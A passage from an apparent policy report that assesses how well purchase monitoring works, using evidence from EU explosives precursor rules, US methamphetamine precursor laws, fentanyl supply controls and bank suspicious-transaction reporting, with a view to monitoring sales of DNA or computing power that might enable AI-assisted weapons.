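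The European Commission concluded in 2018 that registration "does not deter or prevent criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". National authorities reported that attackers, especially those who planned to die, were willing to identify themselves. After several attacks, investigators found the attackers' real names in the records, which the police had often not received in time to act on.

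The seller had collected the right information, but r in the earlier formula, the probability that a catch stops the buyer for good, was close to zero. A list of names with no judgement about who is suspicious is also a poor substitute for a report. Even if the police had received every list promptly, they would have had to pick out a few attackers from a great many people with ordinary reasons to buy.

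These findings come from individual investigations. Registration may also have deterred some people who were less committed or more afraid of prison, but nobody could count them. Still, the failures involved the people whom a counter-terrorism law most needs to stop, and the 2019 regulation dropped the registration option. The same objection applies to any scheme for AI-assisted weapons that relies mainly on buyers' fear of leaving a trace.

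### Keeping the list up to date

These controls apply only to listed chemicals. The criteria for listing a chemical are the threat it poses, the volume of trade in it, and whether a weaker version would serve lawful users while being much harder to misuse. These criteria can conflict, because the chemicals that are easiest for attackers to obtain are often the ones with the most lawful trade to disrupt.

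The Commission can add chemicals to the reportable list and adjust the limits for restricted ones without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change by objecting within two months. In an emergency, a change can take effect at once. But adding a chemical to the restricted list requires ordinary legislation, which can take years. A single country can act faster by restricting a chemical on its own territory, subject to review by the Commission.

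According to *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023), the European Commission did not use its powers to add chemicals or change limits between July 2019 and October 2023. Its expert group considered some new substances but did not find a change necessary. The report also says the threat from homemade explosives "remains high and continues to evolve". The threat could remain high without a change being necessary if the existing lists already covered the chemicals attackers were using.

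By 2024, however, the Commission was considering broader changes. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page tracking the planned revision, describes an initiative to fix shortcomings in the rules and possibly extend them to other high-risk chemicals usable in attacks. Such an extension would make the law more relevant to chemical weapons. The European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* describes a 2025 consultation on the threat from unlisted precursors, ways to control them, and the regulation's costs and effect on fundamental rights.

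The regulation required a full evaluation by 2 February 2026. The European Commission was still working on it in November 2025, and in its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 it described the review of the regulation as ongoing. The Commission also wrote in the agenda that terrorists are still interested in homemade explosives, citing manuals that circulate online.

The pace of revision may matter more as AI improves. According to the 2018 memorandum, terrorists were developing new methods, partly to get round the controls. If a model on a private computer can speed up that work, a list that legislators revise every few years will be out of date more of the time. Reporting rules can adapt faster than bans because the Commission can extend them itself and they burden lawful buyers much less. That is a reason to make a suspect chemical reportable before deciding whether to restrict it.

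### What the evaluations could measure

The evaluation behind the 2018 proposal covered the older law. Its clearest finding was that fewer precursors were available to the public. Some companies had withdrawn products, and in some countries that issued licences, even people entitled to buy a restricted chemical struggled to find one. Sellers also reported more suspicious transactions, and police cases involving precursors fell significantly in several countries.

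The fall in availability is an important result. It puts products out of reach of careful attackers as well as careless ones, and does not depend on detecting either. But this benefit comes more from restriction than from monitoring, and restriction also burdens hobbyists and other lawful customers. It is not evidence that monitoring purchases finds weapon-makers.

The evaluation also found large gaps in how countries applied the law. The number of reports varied greatly between countries, some sellers knew very little about their duties, and not every country carried out systematic inspections. So coverage was well below 100%, although nobody had a good estimate of the actual figure.

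The increase in reports is hard to interpret. In the earlier example of a million buyers, five of whom are dangerous, and a false-positive rate of 1%, sellers would file about 10,000 reports if they flagged none of the five and about 10,005 if they flagged all of them. Almost all of these reports would be false alarms, so the total is almost useless for estimating the detection rate. It could double because sellers have become more alert, because they have become more nervous about harmless customers, or because more shops have heard of the rules.

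Under the 2019 regulation, countries must send the Commission annual figures for reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances, licence applications and licences issued, awareness campaigns, and inspections. For most of these, they must separate online from offline activity. The figures show whether the system is operating, but they would be much more useful alongside the total number of sales and the outcome of each report, which countries don't have to include. The Commission can also ask for other evidence under a separate monitoring programme.

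If countries published the outcomes of reports, researchers could calculate the share that concerned a dangerous person and judge whether following up on reports was worthwhile. They still could not calculate the detection rate, because that also requires the number of dangerous buyers whom nobody reported.

Attacks are too rare for a change in their frequency to show whether a law works. Suppose a country suffers one attack with a homemade bomb every five years on average, and the attacks occur independently. It then has about a 37% chance of going five years without one even if its law achieves nothing. Comparing countries that chose bans with those that chose licences or registration would help a little, but the governments that feel most threatened may also adopt the strictest rules, which could make a good law look useless.

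### What foiled plots and attacks can show

The system worked as intended in Germany in 2015, when a shop reported a suspicious purchase of explosives precursors and helped the police stop a planned attack on a cycling race in Frankfurt. The shop did not need to know what the customer was planning to see that the purchase was suspicious. Reports from sellers also helped to prevent attacks in several other cases.

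The European Commission gives five examples of attacks carried out with homemade explosives: Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and Parsons Green in London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. All five happened after the 2013 law entered into force and before the stricter regulation applied. In some cases that the authorities investigated, terrorists had obtained chemicals covered by the 2013 law without stealing them. Sellers can detect a plotter, as the Frankfurt report shows, but they did not do so reliably.

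Dividing the successes by the total would not give a reliable success rate, because foiled, abandoned and unnoticed plots do not enter the public record in the same way. Suppose that 20 people buy listed chemicals to make a bomb, with the following results.

| What happens | People | Cases the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
| A seller's report leads to an arrest | 6 | 4 |
| Police find the person by other means | 3 | 3 |
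| The person carries out an attack | 3 | 3 |
| The person gives up or fails, and nobody notices | 8 | 0 |

Sellers detected six of the 20, so the true detection rate is 30%. Researchers can count correctly and still get a different rate, depending on which cases they include. Using all the public cases gives four detections out of ten, or 40%. Comparing only the plots that sellers reported with the attacks that succeeded gives four out of seven, or 57%. Studying only completed attacks gives zero, because the people stopped by a seller's report are in a different row of the table.

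The number of plots detected is also larger than the number of attacks prevented. Of the 14 people in the table whom sellers did not report, only three went on to attack. If the six whom sellers did report were similar, only one or two of them would have attacked if they had not been arrested. Counting all six arrests as prevented attacks would therefore overstate the benefit several times over. The six arrests might still be well worth making, since nobody could have known in advance which of the six was the most dangerous.

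The table can also understate the effect of the controls, since it leaves out anyone who gave up on making explosives because the chemicals were too hard to get or buying them seemed too risky. A law that worked entirely by discouraging people would lead to no foiled plots or arrests, so it would look useless if judged by them.

The most recent of the five attacks that the Commission names was in 2019, but it is too early to credit the stricter regulation for the gap since then. The list gives examples and may be incomplete, and the gap began before the regulation applied in February 2021. Attackers may also have changed their methods for other reasons. The European Commission's 2026 agenda notes the use of knives and vehicles, which require no monitored purchase.

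If chemical controls did contribute to that change, they displaced some attackers to other weapons, which was probably beneficial. A person with a knife usually kills fewer people than a person with a bomb, although an attack with a vehicle can be just as deadly. Purchase monitoring can therefore reduce harm without detecting the attacker. Switching from a pandemic pathogen to almost any other weapon would greatly reduce the harm.

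Staged purchases would give a better measure of at least one part of the system. Inspectors could send trained buyers to a random sample of sellers, then record how many sellers refused the sale and how many reported it. This would show whether sellers notice the signs they are supposed to notice under the law, though it would reveal little about how a real attacker behaves. Inspectors could also stage reports, with the knowledge of a few senior officials, to measure how long a contact point takes to pass one to an investigator. Neither test requires an estimate of the number of bombers.

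## What drug precursor controls did to supply

Attacks with homemade bombs are too rare to show whether chemical controls work, but illegal drug production is common enough to provide usable statistics. Methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, is the best-measured case. Most American production has depended on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are used in cold medicines and which only large industrial plants can readily make. Controls on these chemicals began on known dates, and government agencies were already recording the drug's price and purity, hospital admissions, arrests and the laboratories police found.

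Congress passed four laws on these precursors between 1988 and 2000. Producers responded to each law by switching to sources it did not cover, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). The main question about drug controls is how much of their effect this displacement cancels.

### The action against suppliers in 1995

The largest disruption came in mid-1995, when the federal government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked what happened to the drug and its users before and after.

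| Measure | Initial change | Return to roughly the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

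The changes were so large and abrupt that it is hard to attribute them to anything but the government's action. The recovery is harder to interpret, because the study relies mostly on changes over time and other things may have changed during those 18 months. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the action prevented roughly four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a real but small gain for what may have been the government's greatest success against the supply of an illegal drug.

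In *It's hard to change a market*, Shostack quotes the study's conclusion that the success was due to a highly concentrated market for the inputs and may be difficult to repeat where sources are less centralised. Even with such a concentrated market, the government disrupted it for less than two years.

### Retail limits on cold medicines

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing the precursors, and a federal law then applied similar rules nationwide. Most of the state rules limited how much a customer could buy, put the products out of customers' reach, and required identification. In 24 states, shops also had to keep a log of buyers.

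Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare the change in a state when its rule began with the change over the same period in states where nothing new had happened. In its simplest form, their model is:

outcome = β × (rule in force) + state effect + month effect + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country. β is the estimated effect of the rule after both adjustments. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated that effect, because the number of laboratories had begun to fall nationally before most of the rules existed.

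The rules reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by about 36%, a drop of five a month in a typical state that had been finding 14. The fall was clear for small and medium-sized laboratories, but the estimated fall for the largest was smaller and statistically uncertain. Total production capacity within a state fell by about 26%.

The 36% reduction is in discovered laboratories, and the number of working laboratories may have fallen somewhat more. Some police departments visited people whose names appeared repeatedly in the logs, so the rules may have made each laboratory easier to find. If a rule halved the number of laboratories but made each one 10% more likely to be discovered, the number discovered would fall by only 45%.

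There was no matching fall in consumption. The share of workers who failed drug tests did not change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about a tenth. Drug tests in hospitals and arrests showed no clear effect either. The price did not rise, and purity, if anything, increased.

The lack of a fall in consumption is only weak evidence that other suppliers replaced what the closed laboratories had made. According to a federal estimate, domestic laboratories other than the largest supplied only 35% of American consumption in 2004. If that supply fell by 26% and nobody replaced any of it, total consumption would have fallen by about 9%, which the workplace tests could barely have detected. The tests also show whether someone has used the drug in the past few days, and are much less sensitive to how much they used.

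Other evidence is stronger. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, a study of hospital patients, cites official figures showing that US production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015. Yet from 2007 to 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56% to 92%, as larger producers abroad supplied American users.

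A similar shift may have happened in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds no clear reduction in arrests or non-fatal poisonings after precursor controls there, but it does find that organised crime played a growing role.

### Sales logs against prescriptions

The American retail rules reduced the number of domestic laboratories only temporarily. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, counting dumpsites and seizures of equipment as well as working laboratories. The number fell until 2007 and then rose again. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013) attributes the rebound mainly to a new small-scale production method and to organised evasion of the purchase limits.

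Most states that acted linked shops' logs electronically, so that a shop could see a customer's purchases elsewhere and the system could block a sale above the limit. Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 instead required a doctor's prescription.

Electronic logs are the closer equivalent of purchase monitoring, and their record is poor. In 2011, the main system covered 11 states and recorded about 15.5 million purchases and 435,000 blocked attempts, or roughly 3% of the total. But laboratory incidents kept rising in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest. Between the year each state began tracking and 2011, incidents went from 223 to 1,006 in Oklahoma, from 903 to 2,326 in Tennessee, and from 442 to 1,758 in Kentucky. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury (2014) found no substantial fall in incidents after the state joined the national system in 2012. Incidents might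 have risen faster without the logs, since they were rising nationally.

One reason may be that blocking a sale can remove evidence the seller would otherwise report. Officers in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that under their earlier systems, buyers who exceeded the limit had committed an offence, which could justify an arrest or search. Once the system blocked such purchases, hardly anyone exceeded the limit and suspects became harder to identify. At least for rare and very dangerous buyers, a system that quietly alerts investigators may be better than one that only stops the sale.

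The logs were more useful when police already had a suspect. A Tennessee task force set the system to notify it when a particular person bought the medicine. After one alert, it found that he had sold the medicine to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. Other officers used the records to support a prosecution after finding a laboratory by ordinary means, such as an informant or a traffic stop. Europe's registers of explosives buyers had much the same limitation.

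Prescription rules seem to have done better, though their effect in Oregon is hard to assess. Laboratory incidents there had already fallen by nearly 63% from their peak before the rule began, and incidents in neighbouring states without such a rule later fell by between 76% and 94%. Even so, GAO estimated with a statistical model that the rule was associated with a fall of more than 90%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, are more doubtful, because Oregon had too few laboratories left for a large further fall.

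Mississippi still had many laboratories in 2010, which makes it a better test. Cunningham and colleagues built a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other places that resembled the real one before the law. Over the next two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the roughly 3,400 in the synthetic version. The researchers repeated the comparison for each of the other states as if it had passed the law, and none diverged from its synthetic version as much as Mississippi did. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

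The 77% estimate depends heavily on which states Mississippi is compared with. Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky make up nearly three-quarters of the synthetic state, and incidents were rising in all three. In Mississippi's other neighbours, incidents fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011. Some of that fall may reflect Arkansas's own stricter rules, or the months in 2011 when federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out and local police had less reason to report them. The estimate would also be too high if Mississippi's law pushed some production into Tennessee, because that would add laboratories to the comparison group.

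Incidents fell by nearly half in the area of south-eastern Missouri where most communities had adopted local prescription rules, while they rose by almost 7% in the state as a whole. Prescription rules probably reduced small-scale production substantially, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Sales records showed some displacement to neighbouring states, where people with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases after those states joined the electronic system. Many of these buyers presumably had colds, but police in both states that required prescriptions traced much of the medicine they found in drug laboratories to places with looser rules. Arkansas and Alabama later restricted sales to such visitors.

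The rule affected many more lawful customers than criminals. Recorded sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and sales of the main alternative decongestant did not rise to compensate. GAO could not tell how much of the drop came from drug producers and how much from patients who went without. It heard of few complaints, but nobody had surveyed consumers.

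Both states have since gone back to sales without a prescription, with electronic logs. Oregon's change took effect in January 2022, according to CHPA (2021), the manufacturers' trade association, which had long opposed the restriction. Mississippi's current rules require pharmacies to use the national log (Mississippi Board of Pharmacy, 2025). The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022) reports that methamphetamine use had risen under the prescription law even as laboratories disappeared. That left a weak case for the law as a way to reduce drug use.

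### Substances that are not on the list

European controls cover the wholesale trade. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU drug precursors regulations* (2020) divides drug precursors into key chemicals, which become part of the drug, and auxiliary chemicals, such as solvents, which help make it.

The Commission concludes that the rules have generally prevented the diversion of key chemicals used to make synthetic drugs from lawful trade into illegal production. But producers responded by using "designer precursors", close chemical relatives of the listed substances, which suppliers make to avoid the controls. Illegal amphetamine production in the EU seems to have kept growing.

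Adding a substance to the list often took several years before 2013. It now takes 12 to 15 months, but producers can usually find a replacement sooner. The law also gives authorities powers over unlisted substances if they have sufficient evidence that somebody intends to make drugs with them. Most member states do not or cannot use these powers, mainly because it is unclear what counts as sufficient evidence.

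Sellers must also report suspicious orders for unlisted substances, and trusted companies receive a confidential list of substances to watch for. This works only if the seller is honest. A company that makes a designer precursor with no lawful use probably knows what its customers are doing and will not report them.

The rules have not prevented the diversion of auxiliary chemicals, which companies trade in enormous volumes. Even if nearly every company complies, a few careless or corrupt ones can supply all that illegal laboratories need. Similarly, criminals need only about 0.01% of the lawful trade in an important chemical for making heroin, and its diversion continued after the EU began to register its end users in 2013.

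The European Commission concludes that the precursor control system can no longer meet the needs it was designed for, but it does not recommend removing the old controls. Producers take the easiest route and would return to the listed chemicals if these became easy to get. A control can therefore still delay criminals and raise their costs even when total drug production is rising.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths

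The most encouraging recent evidence concerns fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. American deaths from synthetic opioids reached 76,000 in 2023, after rising more than 25-fold in 15 years. The annual rate of fentanyl deaths then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Kasey Vangelov and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) argues that a major disruption in supply was largely responsible, drawing on American and Canadian government data and discussions on Reddit.

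The cause of the disruption is less clear. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) describes it as "likely linked" to tighter Chinese controls on precursors. The study itself is more cautious, calling it "possibly tied to Chinese government actions" in a passage quoted by Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*. So the evidence that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker is better than the evidence that precursor controls caused this.

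Other explanations for the fall in deaths include wider access to the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, safer drug use, and the earlier deaths of many of the people at highest risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of drug enforcement, accepts a temporary supply shock as one of several possible contributors. If Chinese controls are the main cause, their effect has lasted longer than that of the 1995 action. Caulkins and Reuter, who both worked on the *Science* study, report in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?* that deaths fell by nearly half over two years.

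### How far the lesson carries over to weapons

The continued availability of methamphetamine, which people often cite as evidence that precursor controls fail, is a reasonable test of drug policy but a misleading one for weapons. When a small methamphetamine laboratory closes, its customers still have money to spend, and another producer can profit by supplying them. A lone weapon-maker has no customers, so if that person gives up, no unmet demand attracts a replacement.

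The number of small laboratories is therefore a better guide than total consumption. It fell by roughly a third under the retail limits, and probably by more under Mississippi's prescription rule. Many of the people who ran them had little training and bought their ingredients in shops, so in some respects they resemble a novice following an AI model's instructions.

Drug precursor controls are an imperfect guide to weapons controls. A person who stopped making methamphetamine could usually buy it instead, which must have made stopping much easier. Someone determined to build a weapon may have no such alternative and may try harder to evade the control. Electronic logs also failed to reduce the number of laboratories, even though drug producers risk detection each time they buy precursors, so a log would probably do worse against a person who buys only once.

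Profits let Europe's illegal drug trade pay specialists to develop new precursors every few years. A lone weapon-maker normally can't do this, but AI could narrow the gap if it lets one person do some of the specialists' work.

A partial reduction also helps less when a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose ten people independently try to make a weapon, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. A control that reduced each person's chance by 77%, the Mississippi figure, would lower this to 38%. If only one person were trying, the same control would lower the risk from 20% to less than 5%.

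## What bank customer checks have achieved

Banking has the largest and oldest system of customer checks. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s. According to Berry's *The 9/11 attacks marked a sea change in bank regulation* (2026), the USA PATRIOT Act overhauled banks' role in detecting money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If governments gave similar duties to sellers of DNA or computing power, those companies would have to judge which of their customers look dangerous, as banks already do.

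### From a new account to a police file

Suppose a bakery opens a business account. The bank verifies the identity of the person opening it and identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. It then gives the bakery a risk rating based on things like its line of business, the countries it deals with and how much cash it expects to handle. A bakery with one owner and local suppliers would probably get a low rating. The bank would give a higher rating to a company that moves money between several countries, and would ask it more questions.

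After that, software compares the account's transactions with what the bank knows about the customer. If the bakery usually deposits €2,000 a week in cash but one day deposits €40,000 and sends it abroad, the software alerts an employee. The employee looks for an innocent explanation and decides whether to file a suspicious transaction report. Under the regulation adopted by the European Union (2024), that decision depends partly on whether the transaction fits the customer's risk profile, so the same payment can be ordinary for one customer and suspicious for another.

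The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, a national office that combines reports with other information and passes the promising ones to the police. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which also lets police search the reports directly.

American financial institutions must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. A suspicious transaction report, by contrast, depends on somebody's judgement.

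### How many reports there are, and who reads them

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious transaction reports in the year to September 2025, the latter up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), police used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. That figure omits agencies that keep copies in their own systems. With those included, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's cash reports during 2023, but this counts only one year of use, so the share eventually opened is presumably higher. Neither figure covers suspicious transaction reports, which police may well open more often. A search can also be useful when nobody opens a report, for example by showing that a suspect has none. Agencies ran more than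 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, nearly all through their own integrated systems.

European countries publish separate figures. The table's Dutch figures come from FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), the German from PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (a law blog's summary of the German unit's report), the Lithuanian from FCIS's *Money laundering prevention*, and the Cypriot from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus-based cross-border firms drive surge in suspicious activity filings, says Mokas* (2026).

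| Country, 2025 | Reports received | What the unit did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Over 3 million unusual transactions | Declared 92,043 transactions suspicious and passed them on |
| Germany | 374,693 | Sent 67,024 analysis reports to other authorities |
| Lithuania | About 102,000 | Assigned 21,295 for detailed analysis |
| Cyprus | Over 24,000 | Passed information to police 572 times |

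France received more than 211,000 suspicious transaction reports in 2024 (McLoone 2025, *211K Suspicious Transaction Reports Filed In France In 2024*). Adding national totals like this one together would mean little. Dutch institutions, for example, report transactions that are merely unusual, and the country's financial intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious. Some institutions file 100 related payments as one report, while others file 100 reports. About half of the transactions have no direct link to the Netherlands.

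In 2025, 60% of the Dutch reports came from fixed thresholds, such as the rule that card companies must report every payment above €15,000. Only 13% of the suspicious transactions in the unit's own investigations came from those reports. A report based on someone's judgement was therefore about ten times as likely to end up in such an investigation. This is probably in part because judgement-based reports explain what seemed wrong, which gives an analyst somewhere to start. A log that only lists everyone who bought a certain product would resemble the threshold reports.

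About half of the transactions the Dutch unit passed on concerned people already under investigation. These transactions can still reveal new information, such as assets unknown to investigators, but they do not identify new suspects.

Germany's financial intelligence unit received 41,743 replies from public prosecutors in 2025 about the outcomes of cases. Only 1,669 (4%) concerned an indictment, a judgment or another court decision. In nearly all the rest, prosecutors had discontinued the case. The unit argues that these figures understate its value, because police regularly use its information to investigate the crime that produced the money. That may be true, but PayTechLaw points out that the unit gives no robust data on how often this happens.

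### The dispute over cost and benefit

Critics think the system achieves very little for its size. In *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023), Europol, the EU's police agency, said that authorities seize less than 2% of the estimated proceeds of organised crime each year. That figure covers seizures from all kinds of investigation, so the share that bank reports made possible must be smaller still. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that most of the 28.7 million American filings in fiscal year 2025 were made only because someone used a large amount of cash.

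The costs are substantial. At 11 institutions that GAO examined in 2020, checking identities took 29% of compliance spending and reporting took 28%, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Some of the reporting looks easy to cut. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have removed at least 90% of cash reports in each year since 2014.

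Defenders reply that seizures are a poor measure of benefit because they leave out criminals who gave up or had to move their money in slower, more expensive ways. They also leave out how records help investigators later. For example, the German unit linked 110 reports in a call-centre fraud and identified 35 more people and ten shell companies. In the United States, according to FinCEN, the FBI arrested 5,957 people in fiscal year 2025 who had ties to these reports.

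In fiscal year 2025, the main subject had at least one report on file in 88.6% of the investigations opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report, usually a suspicious transaction report. The 88.6% figure doesn't show that the reports helped, since people who attract tax investigators often handle a lot of money and would tend to have cash reports anyway. The 11.7% figure is better evidence that reports help detect crimes, and it is respectable given that tax investigators have many other sources of leads.

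The second kind of usefulness matters more when the weapon-maker is unknown to the police. But 11.7% isn't a detection rate, because it leaves out offenders who went unnoticed.

Better statistics would settle some of this dispute, but the United States has not collected them, which is a serious omission after half a century of bank reporting. GAO (2024) found that the government does not gather comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, which makes it hard to tell whether its efforts work. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO had earlier said that police agencies gave FinCEN little information about how they used banks' reports. The benefits may be larger than critics think, but most of the evidence for them shows only that investigators find the records convenient.

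### Terrorist financing

Money laundering tends to involve large sums and repeated transactions, but a terrorist attack may need neither. A person can pay for a knife, a hired van or some household products out of ordinary wages. The payments will look like anyone else's, so a system that flags departures from a customer's normal behaviour has very little to detect.

FinCEN's figures are consistent with this. In fiscal year 2025, about 15% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations were linked to a suspicious transaction or cash report, compared with 39% of its complex financial crime investigations and 48% of those in its organised drug crime programme. The subjects of the terrorism investigations appeared in 636 suspicious transaction reports, roughly one in 7,500 of those filed that year. Many of these investigations probably concern fundraising or support for foreign groups,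 so the share for people planning an attack could be lower.

Financial records are easier to use once investigators have a name. Before an attack, an analyst would have to pick out one customer among millions based on payments that look innocent. Afterwards, the police know whose account to examine, and the same payments can show where the attacker travelled, what they bought and who sent them money. Europe's registers of explosives buyers were also harder to use before investigators had a name.

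Under American law, when police have credible evidence against someone, FinCEN can send the name to financial institutions, which search their own records and report any match. There were 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025, covering 6,883 people, and institutions returned 64,259 matches. Only 58 of the requests concerned terrorism. The procedure can reveal accomplices and perhaps prevent a second attack, but only after someone has identified the first suspect by other means.

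### Too many reports and too few customers

A bank that fails to report a criminal may face a large fine, while a needless report costs it only some staff time. This encourages defensive reporting, in which a bank files a report mainly to protect itself. If p is the probability that a customer is a criminal, L the bank's expected loss from staying silent about a real one, and c the cost of filing, the bank saves money by reporting whenever

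p × L > c

Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to prepare, and failing to report a real criminal would cost it $5 million on average. The bank then saves money by reporting any customer with more than a one in 50,000 chance of being a criminal. It doesn't pay for the hour that an analyst spends on the report, and it loses no money if the analyst then has no time to examine a dangerous customer.

Banks that break the rules face a real threat of punishment. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three firms, including TD Bank, in fiscal year 2025. GAO found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year between 2015 and 2018, though few of these violations involved serious weaknesses in a bank's programme.

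Pressure from supervisors can outweigh every other influence on the number of reports. Dutch card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023. The central bank then told them to report all forms of fraud, including past cases where necessary, and they filed more than 420,000 in 2024. This 39-fold increase does not mean that card crime rose by the same amount.

More reports do not necessarily lead to more detection. The fraud investigated in Germany's "Operation Chargeback" affected over 4.3 million cardholders and caused losses of more than €300 million. It ran for years even though banks and other firms had filed several hundred reports connected with it. The Egmont Group (2026), an association of financial intelligence units, lists defensive and poor-quality reports among the recurring weaknesses of less effective countries in its *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6*. It finds the problem particularly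 in sectors outside finance, a bad sign for monitoring that would depend on chemical or DNA suppliers.

A bank can also protect itself by closing the account. Suppose a customer brings in €200 a year but belongs to a category that needs €500 of extra checks. The bank loses money on this customer even if it is certain they are honest. Banks can close accounts to avoid such costs and risks, a practice often called de-risking, without any evidence against the customer. People and charities that send money to unstable countries are obvious candidates, and GAO published a report in 2021 on proposals to improve banking access for organisations that transfer funds to high-risk countries.

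Account closures can also make detection worse. A customer who moves to a less careful institution or starts using cash leaves fewer useful records, so the bank reduces its own risk but the authorities may know less than before.

### What the recent reforms change

The American reforms of 2026 mostly aim to reduce routine work. In April, FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This could reduce defensive reporting by lowering the expected penalty for one honest mistake. The size of the reduction will depend on whether banks believe that supervisors will be lenient after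 a notorious case.

FinCEN has also cut back on collecting information. In August it permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their beneficial owners to the government. It withdrew a six-year-old plan to record many more small cross-border payments, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes.

On 17 November, FinCEN proposed new rules on customer checks, with 60 days for comment after publication, according to the FDIC (2026), a federal bank regulator. Banks would no longer have to verify a business's owners each time it opened another account. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) reports FinCEN's estimate that businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the affected institutions. Repeating a check on the same information seldom reveals anything new, so the change seems likely to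 save banks work while losing little information.

Europe is centralising its system. From 2028, a new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise the 40 financial institutions that pose the greatest risk, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026). In July, AMLA (2026) began consulting on a common format for reports, which now differ from country to country. Germany already rejects reports that leave mandatory fields empty.

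From 2027, Dutch institutions will have to decide for themselves whether a transaction is suspicious, as Projective Group's *EU-AML Framework alert* (2025) explains. That should remove many reports filed without anyone assessing the transaction. But the institutions also have the most reason to report defensively, so the number of reports could fall by less than expected.

The European Union's *Article 9 Statistics* (2024) may be the most useful of the European changes for judging the system. Unlike the explosives rules, it requires countries to keep figures on what happens after a report is made, as well as on the number of reports.

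### If sellers of DNA or computing power had the same duties

Defensive reporting would almost certainly recur among sellers, because it comes from the penalties rather than anything specific to money. A DNA company that feared a ruinous fine would report every order it didn't understand. Small suppliers with no compliance staff might find it cheaper to turn away amateurs, new companies and customers in certain countries. A fairer rule would punish sellers who fail to run reasonable checks and protect those who ran them and still missed something. The authorities should also tell sellers which reports were useful, so that they can learn to write better ones.

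DNA has few suppliers and specialised customers, so monitoring its sale would produce far fewer reports than banks do. An office could plausibly read every one, which no financial intelligence unit can do with the millions it receives. A DNA order also reveals more than a bank transfer, which shows only an amount and two names. Purchases of computing power reveal less, as bank transfers do, because a large order from a new customer would usually be the start of an ordinary business.

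Sellers could adopt the banks' procedure for searching their records when police have a suspect. Like the records chemical sellers keep, this procedure needs no central register of buyers, but it would not detect a weapon-maker nobody had yet raised a concern about.

American banks may also share information with each other when they suspect money laundering or terrorism, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Yet only about 65,000 suspicious transaction reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025. This suggests that permission alone won't produce much sharing, so a scheme to spot buyers whom several DNA companies have refused would need to make sharing routine.

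## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

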